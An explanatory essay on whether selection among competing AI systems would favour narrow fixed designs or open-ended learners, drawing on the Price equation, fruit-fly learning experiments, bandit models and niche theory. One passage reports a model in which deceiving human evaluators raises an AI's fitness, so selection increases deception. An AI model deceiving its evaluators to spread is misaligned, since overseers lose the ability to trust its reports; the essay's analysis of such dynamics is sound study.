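# Would selection among competing AI systems favour narrow, functional designs or open-ended learners?

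## What would it mean for AI systems to evolve by selection?

Selection is change in a population caused by some variants leaving more copies, or lasting longer, than others. Biologists developed the idea to explain plants and animals, but selection does not require genes, and several researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems compete for computing power, money and users. Developers copy and modify the systems that do well, while those that do badly lose funding and go offline. After enough rounds, the mix of systems in use depends on which ones spread as well as on what engineers set out to build.

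The question is which of two kinds of system this process would favour. A functional system is one that people build and keep for a bounded task, and it does not take on new tasks by itself. An open-ended learner goes on acquiring new skills with no list of tasks fixed in advance. Either kind can found a lineage, meaning the system together with the copies and modified successors that descend from it. ("AI species" is a loose name for a group of similar lineages.)

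### Breadth, learning and open-endedness

The distinction between functional and open-ended systems combines three differences. The first is breadth, the number of tasks at which a system is competent, which is small for a specialist and large for a generalist. The second is whether the system learns after deployment. This is separate from breadth, because a specialist can learn and a generalist can have fixed behaviour, meaning that developers set it before release and experience in use does not change it. The third is open-endedness, which concerns where the learning can lead, since a system may learn every day without moving beyond the task it started with.

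A typical chess engine is at the functional end in every respect. It only plays chess, and it does not learn from games against its users. A spam filter that updates itself is just as narrow, but it does learn. Each time a user marks a message as junk, the filter adjusts the numbers it uses to sort later messages. It can keep learning this way for years and still only filter spam.

A general language model with frozen weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training) is nearly the reverse case. It can draft a contract, translate it and fix a website's code, but its weights stay the same however many conversations it has. The last example is an agent built on such a model, a program that can use software tools as well as answer questions. When the agent works out how to do something, it saves the procedure as a file or a piece of code and reuses it later, so its stock of skills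 grows.

| System | Breadth | Learning after deployment | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Narrow | None | Closed |
| Self-updating spam filter | Narrow | Yes | Closed |
| Language model with frozen weights | General | Nothing that outlasts a session | Wide, but does not grow |
| Agent that builds up its own skills | General | Yes, in stored files | Open-ended in aim |

A language model is neither a functional system nor an open-ended learner. Its users bring it tasks that no developer listed, so its range looks open, but it adds nothing lasting to its own abilities. If large frozen models drive specialised software off the market, that is evidence that selection favours breadth, but not that it favours learning. Similarly, a self-updating spam filter that beats a fixed one is evidence for the advantage of learning, but not of open-endedness.

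### How much deployed models learn in use

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues sort systems by where they keep what they learn. A frozen system keeps nothing from one query to the next. An in-context learner uses what came earlier in the same session and loses it when the session ends. A storage-based learner writes to an external store, such as a chatbot's memory or a folder of "agent skills", and reads from it in later sessions, but its weights do not change. A parameter-based learner changes its own weights or architecture in response to what happens after release. This category excludes new versions from the developer and fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) started by a user, because someone has to decide to make those changes.

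On this scale, the kinds of learning in wide use are in-context and storage-based, while Pacchiardi and colleagues describe weight changes after deployment as a research topic. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, from January 2026, likewise reported that developers freeze a frontier model's weights at deployment, and that a chatbot that seems to remember a user is looking up notes in a separate database. The main technical obstacle to updating weights after deployment is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old knowledge. The closest example of continuous learning that Transformer found in everyday use was the social media algorithm, which adjusts a user's feed in real time.

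Research has advanced only a little since then. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (November 2026) described an experiment by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors in which an open model with 27 billion weights edited some of them itself. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But the model submitted only three edits in eight reported sessions under that protocol, and each session restarted from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Three smaller versions of the model made no edit or broke themselves. The newspaper found no independent replication.

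Storing notes doesn't guarantee improvement either. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* observes that a deployed system can accumulate logs and documents and often be no better on day 500 than on day one. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that most self-improvement loops level off quickly. Bing Liu, a computer scientist interviewed by Transformer, sets a stricter standard. He says a system that learned as people do would collect its own training data from new experiences and work out for itself what problem it was facing. It is therefore fairly safe to call the skill-building agent a learner, but much less safe to call it open-ended.

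### What selection requires

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard statement of the conditions for evolution by selection. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles: individuals differ, the different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness is heritable, so that parents and offspring are correlated in what they contribute to later generations. Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance or require resources to be scarce. Two bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster. By the same reasoning, two AI products in a market with room for both are under selection if one spreads faster.

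Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied the three conditions to AI. Systems vary in their weights, in their prompts (the standing instructions given to a model with each request) and in the code that connects the model to tools and memory. Heredity works through copying, which can be exact, and through fine-tuning, which alters existing weights. Some variants spread more than others (differential propagation) because of how people and firms allocate computing power and money.

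Developers and users introduce variation into a population of AI systems whenever they fine-tune a model, rewrite its prompt or wrap it in different code. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues that heritable variation is not naturally present in modern AI, because many models are single, monolithic entities that cannot generate variation. That is right about an individual model, but it is much less of a problem for a population whose variation comes from outside.

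Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, holds that variation need not be random and draws no line between natural and artificial selection, so variation that people design can still count. He warns, however, that selection may explain less where variation is directed, and this applies to AI with some force. If an engineer finds a fault and repairs it, the engineer is responsible for the repair, and selection determines only whether the repaired version spreads. Who controls the copying may also matter a great deal for where selection leads. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish a breeder scenario, in which humans control it, from an ecosystem scenario, in which an open environment does.

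Heredity is the condition most open to doubt. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, thinks advanced systems may design descendants that have little in common with their parents after a single generation. Hendrycks replies, in effect, that any similarity is enough, and that even a model trained from scratch inherits architectures, datasets and training environments. Godfrey-Smith's stricter test requires parent and offspring to be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations. A fine-tuned copy of an open model easily passes this test, but a flagship model trained from scratch may fail it if every company has adopted the leader's methods and the new model is about as similar to its rivals as to its own predecessor.

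Godfrey-Smith also points out, correcting Lewontin, that fitness itself need not be heritable as long as some trait is. If tall individuals have more offspring this generation and height is heritable, average height rises, even if height brings no advantage in the next generation. A design can therefore spread through the AI population because of conditions that have already ended.

Fitness is best measured as a rate per unit of time, because a count of offspring ignores how quickly they are produced. Suppose that every system of two types leaves two successors, but type A takes one day to do so and type B takes two. After ten days, one A has become 1,024 and one B has become 32. Fitness also has to include survival as well as copying. Biologists disagree about whether a population that only loses members is evolving by selection. Godfrey-Smith largely sides with those who say it is not,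 whereas *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to defend the wider view that it is. The wider view is the practical one for AI, because a renewed contract contributes as much to a design's market share as a contract with a new customer.

### The Price equation

The equation that George Price published in the early 1970s separates selection from everything else that can change a population. In the notation of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, z is the value of some trait, w is relative fitness (scaled so that it averages 1), and

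change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

The selection term is Cov(w, z), the covariance between fitness and the trait across the parent population. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more successors, and negative when they leave fewer. The transmission term is the average difference in the trait between parents and their own successors, weighted by fitness.

Suppose ten AI agents do the same kind of work, five with fixed behaviour and five that learn. Each learner has a z of 1 and each fixed agent a z of 0, so the average z is 0.5. A year later there are again ten agents, six descended from the learners and four from the fixed ones. The number of successors per agent, w, therefore averages 1.2 for learners, 0.8 for fixed agents and 1 overall. The covariance of w and z is the average of w times z, which is 0.6, minus the product of the two averages, which is 0.5.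 The result is 0.1, which means selection has raised the share of learners by ten percentage points.

Now suppose that an operator switched off learning in one of those six descendants, perhaps to save on testing. Five of the ten agents would then learn, the same as a year before. The transmission term is −0.1, which cancels the selection term. Someone who counted the learning agents would see no change and might conclude that learning brought no advantage, even though selection had favoured it. The transmission term also includes improvements that an agent makes and passes on to its copies (with z now standing for skill), because they raise the average without one variant displacing another.

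Gardner also writes the selection term as the slope of fitness against the trait multiplied by the variance of the trait. In the example, that is 0.4 × 0.25, which again gives 0.1. If all ten agents had been fixed, the variance would have been zero, so there would have been no selection for learning, however well a learner would have done. A market in which hardly anyone has offered a learning system is therefore poor evidence that buyers reject learning.

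The equation is true by the definitions of its terms and does not predict anything. The example assumes the values 1.2 and 0.8. Swapping them changes the selection term to −0.1, even though the ten agents and their abilities stay the same.

### Where fitness comes from

Which kind of AI system selection would favour is a different question from which kind is better, because fitness is not the same as quality. Hendrycks defines an AI system's fitness as the degree to which it propagates, and notes that a product which only appears useful can spread too. He gives the example of the web browser Internet Explorer, which benefited from Microsoft's monopoly. Some websites required it, and users could not remove it. Harris treats fitness as the computing power that humans choose to give a program's descendants. In his model, if real capability and deceiving the human evaluators both add to fitness,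 selection increases both.

So the answer also depends on what people reward. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), accuracy rose to 94% under one payment rule and fell to 10% under another, in populations of agents that all ran on the same language model. Buyers choosing from the same catalogue may favour different designs depending on whether they pay for each finished task, for the lowest running cost or for not having to buy a second product.

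The pace of change also matters, because the covariance applies to one period and can reverse in the next. The rules of chess will be the same next year, so an engine has nothing new to learn about the game it was built for. Spammers, however, rewrite their messages to get past filters, so a filter that never changes becomes less effective. A fixed system can still keep up if its developer replaces it more often than conditions change, for example every week when conditions shift every year.

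Learning also has drawbacks. It uses computing power, and a learner makes mistakes on the way and is hard to check. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a cycle in which a developer trains a coding assistant, freezes it, evaluates it and then leaves it in service for months, so one round of testing covers every copy. A system that keeps learning would ideally need a new test after each change, which Pacchiardi and colleagues consider infeasible when the changes are frequent and differ from user to user. They also warn that such a system can become proficient in one domain while getting worse in others. Breadth can be wasteful too, since a firm that needs one simple task done a million times may be paying, on every call, to run a model with many abilities that the task never uses.

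## When does selection favour learning over fixed behaviour?

Learning takes time and involves mistakes, and it can only improve behaviour that isn't already right. Selection therefore favours learning when the improvement lasts long enough to outweigh these drawbacks. Biologists worked out most of the theory for animals, whose behaviour is partly innate (present without experience) and partly learned. The same reasoning applies to any population in which only some individuals learn and learning has drawbacks.

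Learning has an advantage where events change between generations but are regular within a generation, according to a 1991 argument by the ecologist David Stephens that *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994) summarises. A changing environment alone is not enough to favour learning, because if conditions change fast enough, yesterday's experience is useless today.

Suppose a bird eats berries of two colours, one of them poisonous. Selection favours learning which colour to avoid only if the poisonous colour changes between generations but stays the same within each. An innate aversion then soon becomes wrong, while a bird that learns from one poisonous berry can avoid that colour for the rest of its life. If red berries are poisonous in every generation, a bird with an innate aversion to red does at least as well as a learner, and it never has to taste one. If the poisonous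 colour switches from hour to hour, a bad experience with a red berry doesn't help the bird predict whether the next one is poisonous.

For an AI system, the nearest thing to a life is a deployment. Suppose a developer sells the same customer-service agent to a thousand shops. English grammar is the same in all of them, so the developer can settle it before release. Refund rules differ from shop to shop but stay the same for months in each, and this is where an agent that learns on the job should have an advantage. (A shop could also write its rules into the agent's prompt. The agent then gets the information without learning anything, because a person has done the adapting.)

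An inequality can express the same idea. Let f be the probability that fixed behaviour is right, and r the probability that behaviour based on experience is right. Ignoring the resources each requires, learning gives better results when r is greater than f. f is high when the best action rarely changes between generations, and r is high when experience is a good guide to what comes next.

Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, report a consensus among biologists that the predictability and timescale of change are crucial to whether selection favours learning, but add that models define "change" in markedly different ways.

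### Tests with fruit flies

For a long time the theory had little evidence behind it. In *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, Dunlap and Stephens (2009) complained that there were few hard facts about how learning evolves. Fruit flies are convenient for gathering such facts because they can learn and a laboratory can breed a new generation in two weeks.

In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) bred flies under Stephens's conditions. In each generation they put 150 flies from each population in a cage with two surfaces for laying eggs, one made with orange juice and one with pineapple juice. For the first three hours, one of the surfaces also contained quinine, a bitter chemical flies avoid. The researchers then supplied fresh surfaces without quinine, and replaced them with new ones three hours later.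 They bred the next generation only from eggs laid in the last three hours on the fruit that had not been bitter. A fly that remembered which fruit to avoid therefore left more offspring.

The fruit made bitter with quinine alternated between generations, pineapple in one and orange in the next. An innate preference for either fruit would have been right in only half the generations, while experience in the first three hours reliably showed which fruit to avoid for the rest of the day. Eight populations were kept under these conditions, and eight control populations went through the same procedure without quinine.

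At the start, the early taste of quinine had no detectable effect on where the flies later laid their eggs. From about generation 15, the selected populations clearly avoided the fruit that had been bitter, while the controls still did not. Mery (2003), in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, estimates that by generation 23 the better learning gave a 15% fitness advantage under these conditions. When there was no quinine, the two groups had the same preference between the fruits. Selection had changed how the flies responded to experience but not their innate preference, as the theory predicts when the right choice keeps changing.

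In later tests, the selected flies changed their egg-laying after a single 45-minute exposure to quinine, whereas control flies needed three to five. After seven exposures the two groups did equally well, so the selected flies learned faster but did not eventually learn more. The selected flies still avoided the fruit three hours after training, while the controls stopped avoiding it within two. The selected flies also learned to avoid apple or tomato, which their ancestors had never encountered in the experiment. This is some evidence of a general ability, though choosing between two juices is far from open-ended learning.

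At generation 27 of the experiment, an accidental insecticide poisoning wiped out one selected and one control population, and the researchers suspended selection for five generations. Part of the gain disappeared and progress was slower afterwards, probably because the surviving populations had less genetic variation. But the main change had already occurred in several separate populations before the accident.

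Aimee Dunlap varied Stephens's two conditions separately in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009). She kept flies for 30 generations in environments that differed in how reliable experience was and in how much the best action changed. Learning evolved in some environments and non-learning in others, and predicting which required knowing both conditions.

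In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) tested which cues flies would evolve to learn about. They paired quinine with colours or odours and made one kind of cue more reliable than the other. After 40 generations, flies learned better about whichever kind of cue had been reliable in their ancestors' environment. So selection can improve learning about reliable cues without necessarily producing an all-round learner.

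Mery also bred flies in a constant environment, where the same fruit was the right choice in every generation, and they still evolved better learning, contrary to the simplest version of the rule. The likely reason is that f measures how good the fixed behaviour is now, not how good it could become. While the innate preference was still imperfect, flies that used the quinine as a hint did better than those that did not. Likewise, an AI system that learns could have an advantage even at a task that never changes, until a developer builds in the right behaviour.

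### How long a lesson has to last

Being regular within a lifetime is a matter of degree, and a small calculation shows how much regularity is enough. Suppose a fixed system gets 80% of its tasks right. A learner gets only half right during its first 10 tasks, and after that it is always right. Over N tasks the fixed system gets 0.8N right, and the learner (if N is at least 10) gets 5 + (N − 10), which is N − 5. The learner is ahead when

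N − 5 > 0.8N, that is, when N > 25.

The learner makes five mistakes in total, all at the beginning. The fixed system makes one mistake in every five tasks for as long as it runs, so its total matches the learner's at task 25. This break-even point stays the same however harmful mistakes are, provided they are all equally harmful.

In general, if the learner needs k tasks to learn, is right with probability q during that time and a afterwards, and the fixed system is right with probability f, the learner wins when

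N > k(a − q) / (a − f),

as long as a is greater than f. The denominator does most of the work. Raise the fixed system's accuracy from 80% to 95% and the break-even point moves from 25 tasks to 100. At 99% it is 500. If the learner only ever reaches 90%, it needs 40 tasks to overtake a fixed system at 80%, and if it never gets above 80% it never overtakes. A running cost has a similar effect. If learning uses extra computing power worth 5% of a correct answer on every task, the break-even point rises from 25 to just over 33, and at 20% the learner never catches up.

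Selection through short trials can also favour fixed behaviour where learning would serve the buyer better in the long run, because a learner makes most of its mistakes early. A buyer who tries both systems on ten tasks will see five mistakes from the learner and two from the fixed system. Choosing the fixed system on that basis would be wrong if the buyer needs a thousand tasks done, since the learner would make fewer mistakes overall.

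### Whether to explore at all

In this example the learner is certain to learn something useful, but usually an individual can't know beforehand whether there is anything worth learning. *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) analysed that problem with a two-armed bandit, a standard puzzle named after the slot machine. A player repeatedly chooses between two levers, or arms, and sees only the payoff of the one it pulled.

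One lever in their version is safe and always pays 0. The other is risky. At the start of each life, chance sets the risky lever's average payoff, μ, from a bell curve centred on −1, and μ then stays the same until that life ends. Lives therefore differ from each other and are regular inside, as in Stephens's argument. There are three quantities to vary:

- the spread σp, the standard deviation of μ from one life to another;
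- the noise σl, the standard deviation of single payoffs around μ;
- the lifetime T, the number of pulls.

With a small spread, the risky lever is nearly always the worse one, so "always pull the safe lever" is an excellent innate rule. With a spread of 1, the risky lever is better in about 16% of lives, and with a very large spread it is better in close to half. The noise determines how many pulls it takes to find out which lever is better, and Lange and Sprekeler use it as a measure of how hard the task is to learn.

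The player pulls the risky lever n times, estimates μ from the results, and spends the remaining T − n pulls on whichever lever looks better. The best number of exploratory pulls, n*, is the n that maximises

−n + E[(T − n) × μ × p(μ̂ > 0)].

The −n is the expected loss from exploring, since each pull of the risky lever loses 1 on average. In the other term, μ̂ is the player's estimate of μ, and p(μ̂ > 0) is the probability that the estimate is positive, in which case the player stays with the risky lever. E is the average over all the lives the player might have. A player who returns to the safe lever earns 0 from then on, so those cases add nothing. If the total is below zero for every positive n, n* is 0 and the best policy is never to explore.

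The estimate combines the payoffs with the prior expectation of −1, so it turns positive only if the average payoff so far is above σl² / (nσp²). When the noise is 3 and the spread is 1, this threshold is 9 after one pull and 1 after nine. Here are the shortest lifetimes for which the formula makes exploring worthwhile in four cases.

| Spread between lives (σp) | Noise (σl) | Exploring pays if life is longer than |
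|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | about 4 pulls |
| 1 | 0 | about 13 pulls |
| 0.5 | 0 | about 237 pulls |
| 1 | 3 | about 367 pulls |

Without noise, a single pull shows exactly what the risky lever pays, so the only question is whether that information is likely to be useful. Halving the spread from 1 to 0.5 makes the necessary lifetime about 18 times as long, because the risky lever is then so rarely better. In the last row the spread is 1 again, so the player has as much to gain as in the second row, but needs about nine pulls to get a usable estimate, and that estimate will still often be wrong.

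This last case is a less obvious reason not to learn. In a life of 100 pulls with that much noise, the risky lever is still the better choice in 16% of lives, and a player who knew which ones would gain by pulling it. But the player would lose more reward finding out than it would gain from knowing. Lange and Sprekeler conclude that behaviour should be fixed where one answer always works, and also where the right answer varies but would take too long to learn.

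As conditions get worse, the best amount of exploration drops abruptly to zero, because a little exploration is often worse than either exploring more or not exploring at all. In the last row of the table, where a life lasts 367 pulls, a player who explores nine times breaks even with one who never explores. Exploring once lowers a player's expected total by almost as much as if the pull had taught the player nothing, because one noisy payoff hardly ever changes the decision. A player who explores four times does slightly worse still.

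(The fixed n is a simplification. A cleverer player would give up early after a run of terrible payoffs, which would make exploring somewhat cheaper.)

### What trained networks did

A process of gradual improvement may not find the best strategy. Lange and Sprekeler tested whether it would, using recurrent neural networks, whose internal activity carries over from one step to the next and can serve as memory. At each pull, a network received its previous choice, the resulting payoff and a time stamp. Training adjusted the network's weights over 30,000 lives. The weights were frozen within each life, so any learning there happened in context, as it does in a language model during a single conversation.

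The researchers then counted how often each network pulled the risky lever in lives where that lever was always worse. The results agreed well with the theory. Networks trained where exploring was worthwhile explored first and then settled on the better lever. Networks trained where exploring was not worthwhile pulled the safe lever every time, even in lives where the risky one was better. Longer lifetimes made learning worthwhile in noisier tasks.

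Close to the border, the outcome depended partly on chance. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks with different starting weights under conditions where learning was the best strategy by a small margin. Some networks never touched the risky lever, while the rest explored and learned to widely varying degrees. Away from the border, all 1,000 ended up with similar strategies.

This happens because reward dips between the two strategies. A network that has stopped exploring gets less reward if it explores slightly more, so a series of small improvements can't take it to the learning strategy. A lineage of AI systems could get stuck in the same way, with a fixed design that no small change improves even though a proper learner would do better. This evidence is indirect, because the network was trained by gradient descent, which improves one network in small steps, while selection works on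 many variants at once and developers can deliberately make large changes.

They then tested whether the pattern held in a richer task, a small maze with rewards of three sizes. The smallest reward was always in the same place. The medium one could be in any of five places and the largest in any of eleven, and the network could find them only by going there. Each time it reached a reward, it returned to the start. Networks trained for short lives went straight to the small reward every time. Those trained for longer lives searched for the medium reward, and those trained for the longest lives searched for the large one. *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* reports a similar result for simulated evolution, in which populations were less likely to evolve learning when a life lasted 50 steps than when it lasted 500.

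In the maze, a strategy suited to one lifetime could also be poor for another. Networks did worse when they had less or more time in testing than in training, and the loss grew with the mismatch. Lange and Sprekeler give the practical example of a robot trained in simulation that has to adapt to a real body. Its designers want it to adapt quickly so that it does not damage itself, but training it to do so also pushes it towards exploring too little to find the best behaviour.

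### Lifetimes in tasks and product cycles

How long is an AI system's life in this sense? Lange and Sprekeler did not model an environment that changes during a life, but they suspect that the time for which conditions stay similar would play much the same role as lifetime does in their model. For a deployed system, a lesson stops being useful when the task ends, the customer leaves, conditions change or a replacement arrives that does not have the lesson. The earliest of these sets the limit. (Whether a replacement can take over what its predecessor learned is a large question in itself, and one on which AI differs a good deal from flies.)

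Whether learning is worthwhile depends on how many times the lesson comes up before then, which varies enormously between jobs. A support agent that answers 1,000 questions a day passes 25 tasks within an hour. An agent that writes one report a month needs more than two years, and one that prepares annual accounts needs 25 years. If the developer releases a new version every six months and the old version's lessons are lost, the monthly agent writes six reports per version. With the accuracies in the example, it would get three right, while the fixed system would average 4.8.

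However, the support agent's thousand questions cover different problems. It may get hundreds of questions a day about late parcels and one a year about a parcel seized by customs. Within a single deployment, it has time to learn about late parcels, but for the customs case it is safer to rely on what the developer built in. If late parcels work the same way in every shop, the developer can build that in too. Learning has its clearest advantage in matters that come up often in one deployment and differ between deployments.

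A new release can improve both the fixed system and the learner. If it raises the fixed system's accuracy from 80% to 95%, the learner's break-even point goes from 25 tasks to 100, and many learners will never do that many. But the same progress may also make learning faster. A learner that needs two tasks to learn instead of ten would break even against the 95% system after 20. Better base models could therefore make learning after deployment more or less worthwhile, depending on whether they shorten learning faster than they improve first attempts.

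### What learning costs flies, and what it would cost AI

The most familiar disadvantage of learning is that learners perform badly while they are inexperienced. Mery cites bumblebees, which need practice to handle a new flower efficiently, and young birds that die because they are not yet good at gathering food. AI systems also make mistakes on real work while they learn. A developer can reduce these mistakes by paying people to check the system's output for the first few weeks, though their wages then replace the cost of the errors. The developer can also let the system practise in a simulation, but this works only for things that are the same in the simulation as at the customer's site, and those are the things for which learning after deployment was least necessary.

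Mery used the selected flies to test whether an ability to learn puts an individual at a disadvantage even when it doesn't use it. He put ten eggs from a selected or a control population into a vial with ten eggs from a standard laboratory strain and varied the amount of food. When food was plentiful, the selected and control larvae did equally well. When it was scarce, fewer larvae from the selected populations than from the controls survived competition with the standard strain. None of these larvae had been through the learning task. Crosses between the populations gave the same result, so inbreeding was not the cause.

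Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, tested whether using the ability to learn reduces egg-laying or survival. They made flies learn every day for 24 days by switching quinine between pineapple and orange daily, and compared them with flies from the same populations that had nothing to learn. From about day 12, the good learners laid fewer and fewer eggs compared with untrained flies from their own populations. Poor learners given the same training showed no such decline, so it is unlikely that the quinine or the handling caused it. The flies survived equally well in every group.

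Learning may also trade off against lifespan. In *Learning ability and longevity*, Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found that long-lived flies were almost 40% worse at learning when young, but the difference disappeared with age.

The evidence from other species is more mixed. *What are the costs of learning?* reports an experiment in which ten generations of selection produced fast-learning parasitic wasps. The experimenters found only modest trade-offs, and the fast learners' brains were no larger than those of the controls. In *The quick are the dead*, by contrast, pheasants that were slow to reverse a learned association survived longer in the wild, although this correlation cannot show that slow learning was the reason. Learning ability often seems to involve trade-offs, but their size and form depend on the species and on how scarce resources are.

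Computing power is the obvious AI counterpart of the energy that flies spend. A system that changes its weights has to run extra training, and one that keeps notes has to search them and process the retrieved text each time it uses them. A small overhead may matter little to a firm with spare computing power but a lot to one that competes on price per task, which would parallel the fly result about scarce food. The comparison is loose, because an animal has to divide a limited supply of food between its brain and its eggs, while a firm can buy more processors if the learning earns enough to cover their cost.

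An AI firm can also pay for an ability to learn that goes unused. It has to provide secure storage and control what gets into it, even for customers whose agents never learn anything useful. It also has to pay for repeated testing, which has no real equivalent in flies. In work where mistakes are dangerous, testing could cost more than computing, and that cost does not fall just because the learner has become accurate, since someone still has to verify its accuracy.

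The flies' learning improved until about day 12 of daily training and then got worse. Age alone doesn't explain this, because flies of the same age that had lived under standard conditions learned as well as ever. Mery and Kawecki suggest that old memories may have interfered with new ones, with the energy used in learning as the other possible explanation. Catastrophic forgetting in neural networks looks similar, though the experiment doesn't show that the mechanism is the same. A file of notes doesn't fade as a fly's memory does, but it can go out of date. If a refund rule has changed since last year, an agent that trusts its old note about the rule will be wrong more often than one that never took notes.

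The trade-off between learning and lifespan in flies does not carry over to software. The genes that help flies learn when young seem to be connected with how long they live, whereas software's time in service depends on its owner and its competitors. A firm can keep a learning agent running for as long as it is worth its cost, so the time available for learning is partly a business decision. The firm can extend that time by signing longer contracts or changing versions less often. A learning agent may then outperform a fixed one over three years, even if it would have done worse over six months.

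## When does one generalist beat a set of specialists?

A generalist can do more kinds of work than a specialist, but the specialist usually does its own kind better or with fewer resources. Which advantage produces more copies depends on the size of each and on whether the different kinds of work arrive mixed together or one after another. This comparison is only about breadth, so it doesn't matter here whether either system learns.

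### Two ways of averaging

Suppose a specialist leaves 1.5 successors per generation in condition A and 0.4 in condition B, while a generalist leaves 0.9 in both. If the conditions exist side by side and each lineage has half its members in each, a lineage's growth rate is the arithmetic mean of its two figures. This is (1.5 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.95 for the specialist and 0.90 for the generalist. Both lineages are shrinking, since both rates are below 1, but selection depends only on relative growth, so it favours the specialist.

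If conditions alternate for everyone, with A in one generation and B in the next, each type's growth over two generations is the product of its growth factors: 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 for the specialist and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the generalist. The growth factor per generation is the square root of that product (the geometric mean), which is about 0.77 for the specialist and 0.90 for the generalist.

| | Specialist | Generalist |
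|---|---|---|
| Side by side: rate per generation | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Side by side: 1,000 individuals after ten generations | 599 | 349 |
| Alternating: rate per generation | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Alternating: 1,000 individuals after ten generations | 78 | 349 |

If A makes up a share p of the conditions, the specialist's rate is 1.5p + 0.4(1 − p) when the conditions occur side by side and 1.5^p × 0.4^(1−p) when they vary over time. The specialist beats the generalist once p exceeds about 45% in the first case and about 61% in the second. Between those two shares, which one wins depends only on whether the conditions occur side by side or vary over time.

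Biologists call the generalist's strategy bet-hedging, which *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* defines as raising the geometric mean at the expense of the arithmetic mean. It is often best to hedge only partly. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* revisits a published example in which a risky habitat gives a growth rate of 1.2 two-thirds of the time and 0.7 otherwise, while a safe habitat always gives 0.98. The arithmetic mean is highest when all the offspring go to the risky habitat, but the geometric mean is highest when about 80% do. However, the strategy with the highest geometric mean isn't necessarily the one most likely to survive, as the paper's title indicates.

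A model that answers thousands of mixed requests a day is in the side-by-side case, since its good and bad results average out within the day. The alternating case arises only when a whole market changes at once, such as when demand slumps for one kind of work. Even then, a firm can partly protect itself by saving money in good years to cover bad ones. The geometric mean matters most when a bad period does lasting damage because customers leave or the firm closes.

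### What Levins found

The ecologist Richard Levins developed this theory in the 1960s. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) reported that uncertain environments lead to broad niches, while diverse but certain environments lead to specialisation. He followed the principle that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" and reached this result through three models with different simplifications.

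One of the models uses a fitness set. Each possible type is plotted as a point, with its fitness in condition A on one axis and its fitness in condition B on the other. If A and B are similar enough for one individual to tolerate both, the outer edge of the set bulges outwards (the set is convex), and a type in the middle loses little fitness in either condition. Selection then favours a single generalist, whether the conditions occur side by side or in turn. If A and B are very different, the edge curves inwards (the set is concave), and a type in the middle is mediocre in both. Selection then favours a specialist in the more common condition if the two occur side by side, or a mixed population of specialists if conditions change over time.

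The numbers above describe a concave set. If a second specialist has the opposite strengths, with rates of 0.4 in A and 1.5 in B, a population with half of each specialist averages 0.95 in either condition. That beats the generalist's 0.90 even when conditions alternate. If the generalist's rate were 1.0 instead, the set would be convex and the generalist would beat the mixed population whether or not conditions alternate.

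However, something has to restore the half-and-half mix of specialists after every generation. Otherwise, each specialist lineage shrinks to 0.6 times its size every two generations, and so does their total. In Levins's genetic model, interbreeding keeps producing a mix of types. A company that owns both specialists can maintain the mix by spending the profits of one on the other, but two separate companies that own one specialist each cannot. When conditions change for everyone, a set of specialists may therefore need a common owner to beat a generalist.

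In another of Levins's models, a population has a fixed total of fitness to divide among conditions. When the conditions exist side by side, the population does best by putting all its fitness into the most common one. When they vary over time, it does best by dividing its fitness according to how often each occurs, so a condition that holds 70% of the time gets 70% of the total. A developer with a fixed training budget faces a similar choice. But the model assumes that fitness in one condition adds nothing to fitness in any other, which is disputed for AI.

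### Competitive exclusion and niches

A slower-growing lineage doesn't always disappear, but it can't coexist indefinitely with a faster-growing one that depends on the same limiting resource. This is the principle of competitive exclusion. It generalises the result of a 1934 experiment in which the biologist Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, into one flask with one food supply, and one of them died out. Even a small advantage is enough, given time. If one lineage grows 1% faster per generation than another and nothing offsets this, the ratio of its population to the other's increases by a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 generations.

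Bardi's informal essay *The Limits to AIs* applies the principle to AI and stresses that the principle depends on what counts as the same niche. Trees and grasses both live on sunlight, and trees usually win by shading the grass, but above a certain altitude trees can't grow and grass gets the light. According to McPeek (1996), ways of avoiding vertebrate predators conflict with ways of avoiding invertebrate ones, so lakes with different top predators have different sets of species.

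A specialist and a generalist can coexist in different niches if each limits its own growth more than the other's. A specialised model for reading invoices may take over all of that work, but it can't grow beyond the supply of invoices. A general model keeps the tasks that are too rare to justify building a specialist. The boundary depends on volume. If a specialised model costs $50,000 to build and saves 2 cents per task, it pays for itself after 2.5 million tasks. An invoice reader may reach that number within months, while a model for translating medieval land deeds probably never will.

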